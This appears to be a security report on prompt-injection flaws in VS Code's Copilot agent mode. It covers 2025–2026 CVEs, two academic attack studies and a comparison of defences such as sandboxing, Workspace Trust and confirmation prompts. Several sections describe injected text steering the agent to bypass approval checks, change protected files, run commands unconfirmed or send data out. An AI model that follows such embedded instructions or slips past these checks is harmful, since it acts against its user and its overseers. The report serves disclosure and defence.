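Microsoft credited CVE-2025-62222 to "Anonymous". In *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat*, ahacker1 (2026) wrote on 13 May 2026 that he had found the first prompt injection in VS Code that led to remote code execution through "code with agent mode". He describes a maintainer clicking the button on an issue and Copilot automatically acting on the description. His account closely matches Microsoft's advisory and is the best evidence that the unnamed mode was the one the button started.

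ahacker1 is plausibly the anonymous finder, but he does not mention the CVE number in his post or say how Microsoft credited him. He also describes the earlier fix as adding a confirmation for sensitive actions, which fits September's release at least as well as November's. He may have reported the route before the confirmation existed, and someone else may have found the gap for new files. According to ahacker1, the patches still left a way for an injected agent to change sensitive files without a meaningful confirmation.

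## Later flaws, tests and defences

Between February and September 2026, at least ten more vulnerabilities in Copilot, or in the parts of VS Code that serve it, became public. Microsoft describes three of them as involving an attacker's content steering the agent. For several others, it published too little to show whether prompt injection was involved.

The number alone doesn't mean that the agent was becoming less safe, because Microsoft was disclosing flaws in all its products at a very high rate. Childs (2026) counted about 1,090 new Microsoft CVEs in November, after roughly 1,400 in October, in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*.

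### Where the agent followed the attacker's text

The confirmation for sensitive files failed again in May 2026, six months after the November patches. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-41109 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes an attacker embedding instructions in content that Copilot processes and treats as trusted. The attack bypasses the checks that decide which files need approval, and can change protected files "without the user's knowledge or consent". Microsoft scored the vulnerability 8.8, the same as CVE-2025-55319 and CVE-2025-62222, and fixed it in version 1.119.1.

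The rest of that advisory is muddled. Microsoft lists only VS Code as affected but writes that the user must open a crafted package file "in Visual Studio". It gives retrieving sensitive data as its example of the harm, although the safeguard controls changes to files. Microsoft did not publish how the attack got past the path check, so the flaw could be a variant of November's path flaw or unrelated to it.

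Two more followed on 11 August, both fixed in version 1.132.1. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes an agent that writes files outside the workspace after processing "specially crafted content". The attack works only if edits are approved automatically. Microsoft doesn't use the words "prompt injection", but that is almost certainly what it describes. The weakness class is missing authorisation, which suggests that VS Code did not check the file location at all when edits were approved automatically.

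In Stepankin's 2025 attack, writing outside the workspace was enough to run code. Microsoft scored the August flaw 7.1 and recorded no loss of confidentiality, which treats the unwanted write as the only damage. The score is too low if the agent could have written to a file that makes the editor start a program, but Microsoft has not said which locations the agent could reach.

The other August flaw is the closest successor to the two vulnerabilities of 2025. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-70335 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* describes an injection more clearly than any of the other advisories. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, a repository file or a tool response. If the user runs the agent on that content, the agent may run commands "without prompting for confirmation". Microsoft judged exploitation "more likely". It credited Daniel Weglowski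 and Tarek Nakkouch, who were also among those credited for CVE-2025-55319.

Microsoft does not mention a settings file this time, so the terminal's own confirmation may have failed. The cause may be the rules that let certain commands run without confirmation. Microsoft acknowledges in *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of VS Code's current documentation, that these rules rely on "best-effort command parsing". A misread command could therefore match a rule meant for a harmless one. The flaw's weakness class, operating system command injection, would fit that explanation, but such labels were a poor guide to the fixes in 2025.

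### Advisories that leave the cause open

Microsoft's only explanation of CVE-2026-21518, from February, is preserved in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-21518* (2026), which says the flaw "allows impersonation" and so could bypass authentication. The people who found it describe a command injection instead. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code mcp.json Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), VS Code used text from a project's `mcp.json`, the file that configures MCP servers, in a system call without validating it. The victim only had to open a malicious project. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) adds that VS Code did not always require Workspace Trust before starting MCP servers.

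Neither account requires a language model to process any input, so this was probably an ordinary flaw in the editor. Microsoft first scored it 6.5, with no loss of confidentiality or availability. A later copy of the record, STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code*, gives a score of 8.8 and also lists the Copilot Chat extension as affected. The Zero Day Initiative finders reported their version on 5 March, more than three weeks after Microsoft published the CVE, so Microsoft may have merged a second report into the first.

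In June, Microsoft described CVE-2026-45482, a path traversal flaw in Copilot Chat, with the same sentence about impersonation that it had used for February's command injection flaw. The sentence looks like stock text, since neither type of weakness has much to do with impersonation. Microsoft scored the June flaw 8.4 and marked it as needing no user interaction, which is odd for an agent that waits for a request. The attack may not have gone through the agent, or the score may be wrong.

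In an update to that advisory, Microsoft noted that it had merged the chat extension into VS Code, so users no longer have to check two version numbers. Version 1.123.2 contains the fix.

CVE-2026-81380, from September, involved data leaving the machine. The official description, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-81380* (2026), is one sentence about command injection that discloses information over a network. Action1's *CVE-2026-81380* adds that an attacker could cause agent mode to send workspace data and environment variables to a service the attacker controls. Neither source describes injected instructions, although Action1's account sounds like prompt injection. Action1, which sells patching software, calls the flaw critical and recommends deploying the fix the same day. The flaw's score is only 5.3, partly because Microsoft considered the attack difficult.

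| What failed | CVE (2026) | Fixed in VS Code | Evidence of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before an MCP server starts | CVE-2026-21518 | 1.109.2 | None; opening a project was enough |
| Approval for sensitive files | CVE-2026-41109 | 1.119.1 | Microsoft describes it |
| Dialog for installing an MCP server | CVE-2026-41613 | 1.119.1 | None; the user clicked a link |
| Path check in Copilot Chat | CVE-2026-45482 | 1.123.2 | Too little published |
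| A default setting in Copilot Chat | CVE-2026-50519 | 1.123.2 | Too little published |
| Protection of a work account's sign-in token | CVE-2026-47282 | 1.128.1 | None; the user opened a malicious file |
| Limit on writing outside the workspace | CVE-2026-65675 | 1.132.1 | Microsoft implies it |
| Confirmation before commands | CVE-2026-70335 | 1.132.1 | Microsoft describes it |
| Control over outgoing data | CVE-2026-81380 | 1.136.2 | Plausible, not shown |
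| Protection of credentials | CVE-2026-81381 | 1.136.2 | Too little published |

Microsoft knew of no attacks exploiting the three flaws that involve an agent following an attacker's content, but users still have reason to update quickly. Childs argues that AI is better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding new flaws in closed-source software, which helps attackers target users who delay updating.

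### The same weakness in other tools

Other developers made the same mistakes. In September 2025, the makers of Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside VS Code, disclosed that it did not protect workspace configuration files as it did the `.vscode` folder. Two months later, Microsoft fixed the same omission in Copilot (CVE-2025-64660). Ari Marzouk's wider survey of AI coding tools, IDEsaster, included many attacks that combined an agent's ability to edit files with an old editor feature, a combination no vendor had planned for.

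The browsers inside these tools are a newer weak point. On 29 October 2026, the security company Forever Security published flaws in the embedded browsers of VS Code, Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that each developer had given its browser powers that a normal browser would never grant to a web page. Zorz (2026) reports in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that a single file could read a developer's whole disk in VS Code and Codex, and that neither vendor had released a fix by the day of publication. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits from alarm about them, but Cornelißen found the technical account well documented.

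Two academic studies from September 2025 tested coding agents more systematically. *Your AI, My Shell* ran 314 attack payloads against Cursor and Copilot in five development scenarios and reported success rates of up to 84.1%, but that maximum does not show how often attacks on Copilot typically succeed. Counting the commands that ran also overstates the harm if some of them did not achieve what the attacker wanted. *Takedown* examined eight coding agents and got five of them to run commands without the user's approval, which suggests that the weakness lay more in a common design than in any one product.

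Both studies used models from 2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so the old success rates are a poor estimate of today's risk. The results are still relevant, though, because Microsoft treated injected instructions as a workable way to control the agent in its August 2026 advisory, and it lists prompt injection in its current documentation among the limitations users should watch for.

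### What each defence interrupts

An attack has to put text into the model's context, make the model follow it, get a tool call past VS Code's checks and then do something useful to the attacker on the machine. The available defences act at different steps.

| Defence | Step it interrupts | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace Trust | The agent starts work in a hostile project | No agents in untrusted projects | Trusted projects can still receive hostile text |
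| Training the model | The model follows the attacker | Work for the model's developer | It lowers the odds without ruling the attack out |
| Confirmation | The tool call runs | The user's time and attention | The user may approve without reading |
| Protected settings files | The agent loosens its own restrictions | More prompts during configuration work | Commands can change the same files |
| Sandbox | A command reaches files or networks | Set-up, and some commands fail | File-editing tools work outside it |
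| Container or cloud machine | Damage spreads to the developer's computer | A separate environment to maintain | Credentials inside it remain exposed |

Workspace Trust is the bluntest of these defences. VS Code disables agents in any folder the user has not trusted, which blocks prompt injection from a malicious README in a newly downloaded project. It does not block injection through an issue that a stranger files on a project the user already trusts.

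When VS Code added its check for changed MCP servers in 2025, it prompted the user again after each change. According to Microsoft's trust and safety documentation, a server configured in the workspace now inherits the workspace's trust, which users may not expect, while a change to a server from another source can still trigger a new prompt. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* therefore advises users to inspect workspace server configurations before trusting a project. However, an injected agent could add a server after the user has trusted the project, and the approval for sensitive files may then be the only prompt before the attacker's program runs.

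That approval covers only edits the agent makes through VS Code's editing tools, and Microsoft writes that it is no "guarantee against changes from commands and other tools". If the agent runs a script that rewrites a settings file, VS Code may not recognise the change as a sensitive edit. Auto-approval modes can also skip the check. The rule against an agent changing its own permissions therefore works well against the attacks of summer 2025, which used the edit tool, but less well against an agent that can already run commands.

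Organisations can manage some restrictions centrally so that users cannot change them, but these restrictions still need testing. VS Code can now run agents through several harnesses, the programs that carry out an agent's loop. Microsoft warns that the Claude and Codex harnesses cannot enforce the controls an organisation sets for Copilot. VS Code disables both harnesses when those controls apply, unless an administrator allows an exception. Within Copilot, a policy that bars automatic approval of a tool does not always require a person to confirm each call.

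Written instructions to the agent are an even weaker defence. A project can tell its agent never to touch settings files, but Microsoft says instructions "aren't an enforcement boundary".

### Sandboxing and its default

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files and networks a command can use once it runs. The same limits apply to any programs the command starts. They cover even auto-approved commands, so the sandbox is the main protection left for people who have turned confirmations off.

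In February, GitHub (2026) listed VS Code's sandbox as experimental and available only on macOS and Linux. In June, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of local sandboxes for Copilot that also covered Windows and let companies enforce the settings centrally.

Sandboxing appears to be off by default in VS Code. In its security guide, Microsoft tells users to turn it on where their system supports it, and *Manage approvals and permissions* lists a separate setting for it, `chat.agent.sandbox.enabled`. GitHub says explicitly that local sandboxing is off by default in the standalone Copilot app, with exceptions.

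Turning on the sandbox would have helped only partly against the 2025 attacks. In Rehberger's version, the final command ran in the terminal, so the sandbox could have kept it from reaching private files elsewhere on the disk. But the agent had first rewritten the workspace settings with a built-in file tool, and those tools still run outside the sandbox. Stepankin's attack ended with VS Code launching a program as an MCP server. The sandbox covers such servers only if the user has configured it to.

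Data theft is a bigger problem. The Copilot sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, so an injected command that can read a secret inside the permitted folders can also send it out. Credentials for developer tools may be within reach too. Users can block or limit connections, but many ordinary commands need the network, for example to download a library. To make these limits less disruptive, GitHub (2026) announced in June that VS Code would automatically retry such commands with broader network access while keeping the file restrictions. The retry seems likely to help injected commands too, unless a stricter policy prevents it.

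Containers and cloud machines separate the agent from the developer's computer more thoroughly. However, credentials can still be stolen, as the Codespace token was in 2025, because the agent needs them wherever it runs. Microsoft notes that a cloud session can still affect any service it has access to, and that local approval and sandbox settings do not apply to it.

### Whether confirmations work

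The attacks are the best evidence that confirmation prompts help. Rehberger first had the agent switch confirmation off. The November 2025 flaws gave an injected agent ways around it, and Microsoft describes both CVE-2026-41109 and CVE-2026-70335 as allowing actions without the user's approval. Finders put effort into avoiding the confirmation prompt because a user who asked for a bug to be explained, and is shown an unexpected command, has a chance to stop the attack. The user also knows what they wanted the agent to do, which neither the model nor a fixed rule can determine.

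User approval only works as a defence if the approval dialog shows everything that will happen. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-41613, in the dialog that VS Code opened when a user clicked a link to install an MCP server. The dialog displayed five fields, but VS Code also saved five others that it didn't show. An attacker could use those hidden fields to plant a payload that ran the next time the server started, and even a user who read every line of the dialog would not have seen it. The flaw did not involve prompt injection.

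Most users probably review prompts less carefully after seeing dozens of them. Microsoft cites this "approval fatigue", especially in long sessions, as a reason to use a sandbox. It offers no measurements, so the size of the effect in VS Code is unknown. There is firmer evidence that people want to avoid the prompts altogether. Users complained about constant clicking in 2025, and the VS Code team found that many were enabling global auto-approve without much thought.

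GitHub (2026) has since made that choice easier, announcing in March 2026 that users could turn on global auto-approval by typing a short command, such as `/yolo`, in the chat box. GitHub suggested pairing it with terminal sandboxing, but the two are separate settings, and a user can easily enable auto-approval without sandboxing. CVE-2026-65675, which affected only people who had automated their edit approvals, shows the risk of relying on whatever checks remain.

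VS Code now lets users choose when the agent asks for approval. With Manual permissions, it asks about actions that rules or saved approvals do not already allow. With Assisted permissions, a model reviews actions and decides in the user's place, which removes many of the prompts, but Microsoft warns that the model "can make mistakes". Allow all skips the ordinary prompts.

In June 2026, Techzine reported that version 1.124 had enabled Autopilot by default and described it as letting agents act without approval at every step. Microsoft's current guide says that in Copilot sessions Autopilot controls only whether the agent keeps working, and that the permission level is set separately. Either the feature changed or the report confused the two settings. A user who wants to know whether the agent will ask before running a command has to check the permission level.
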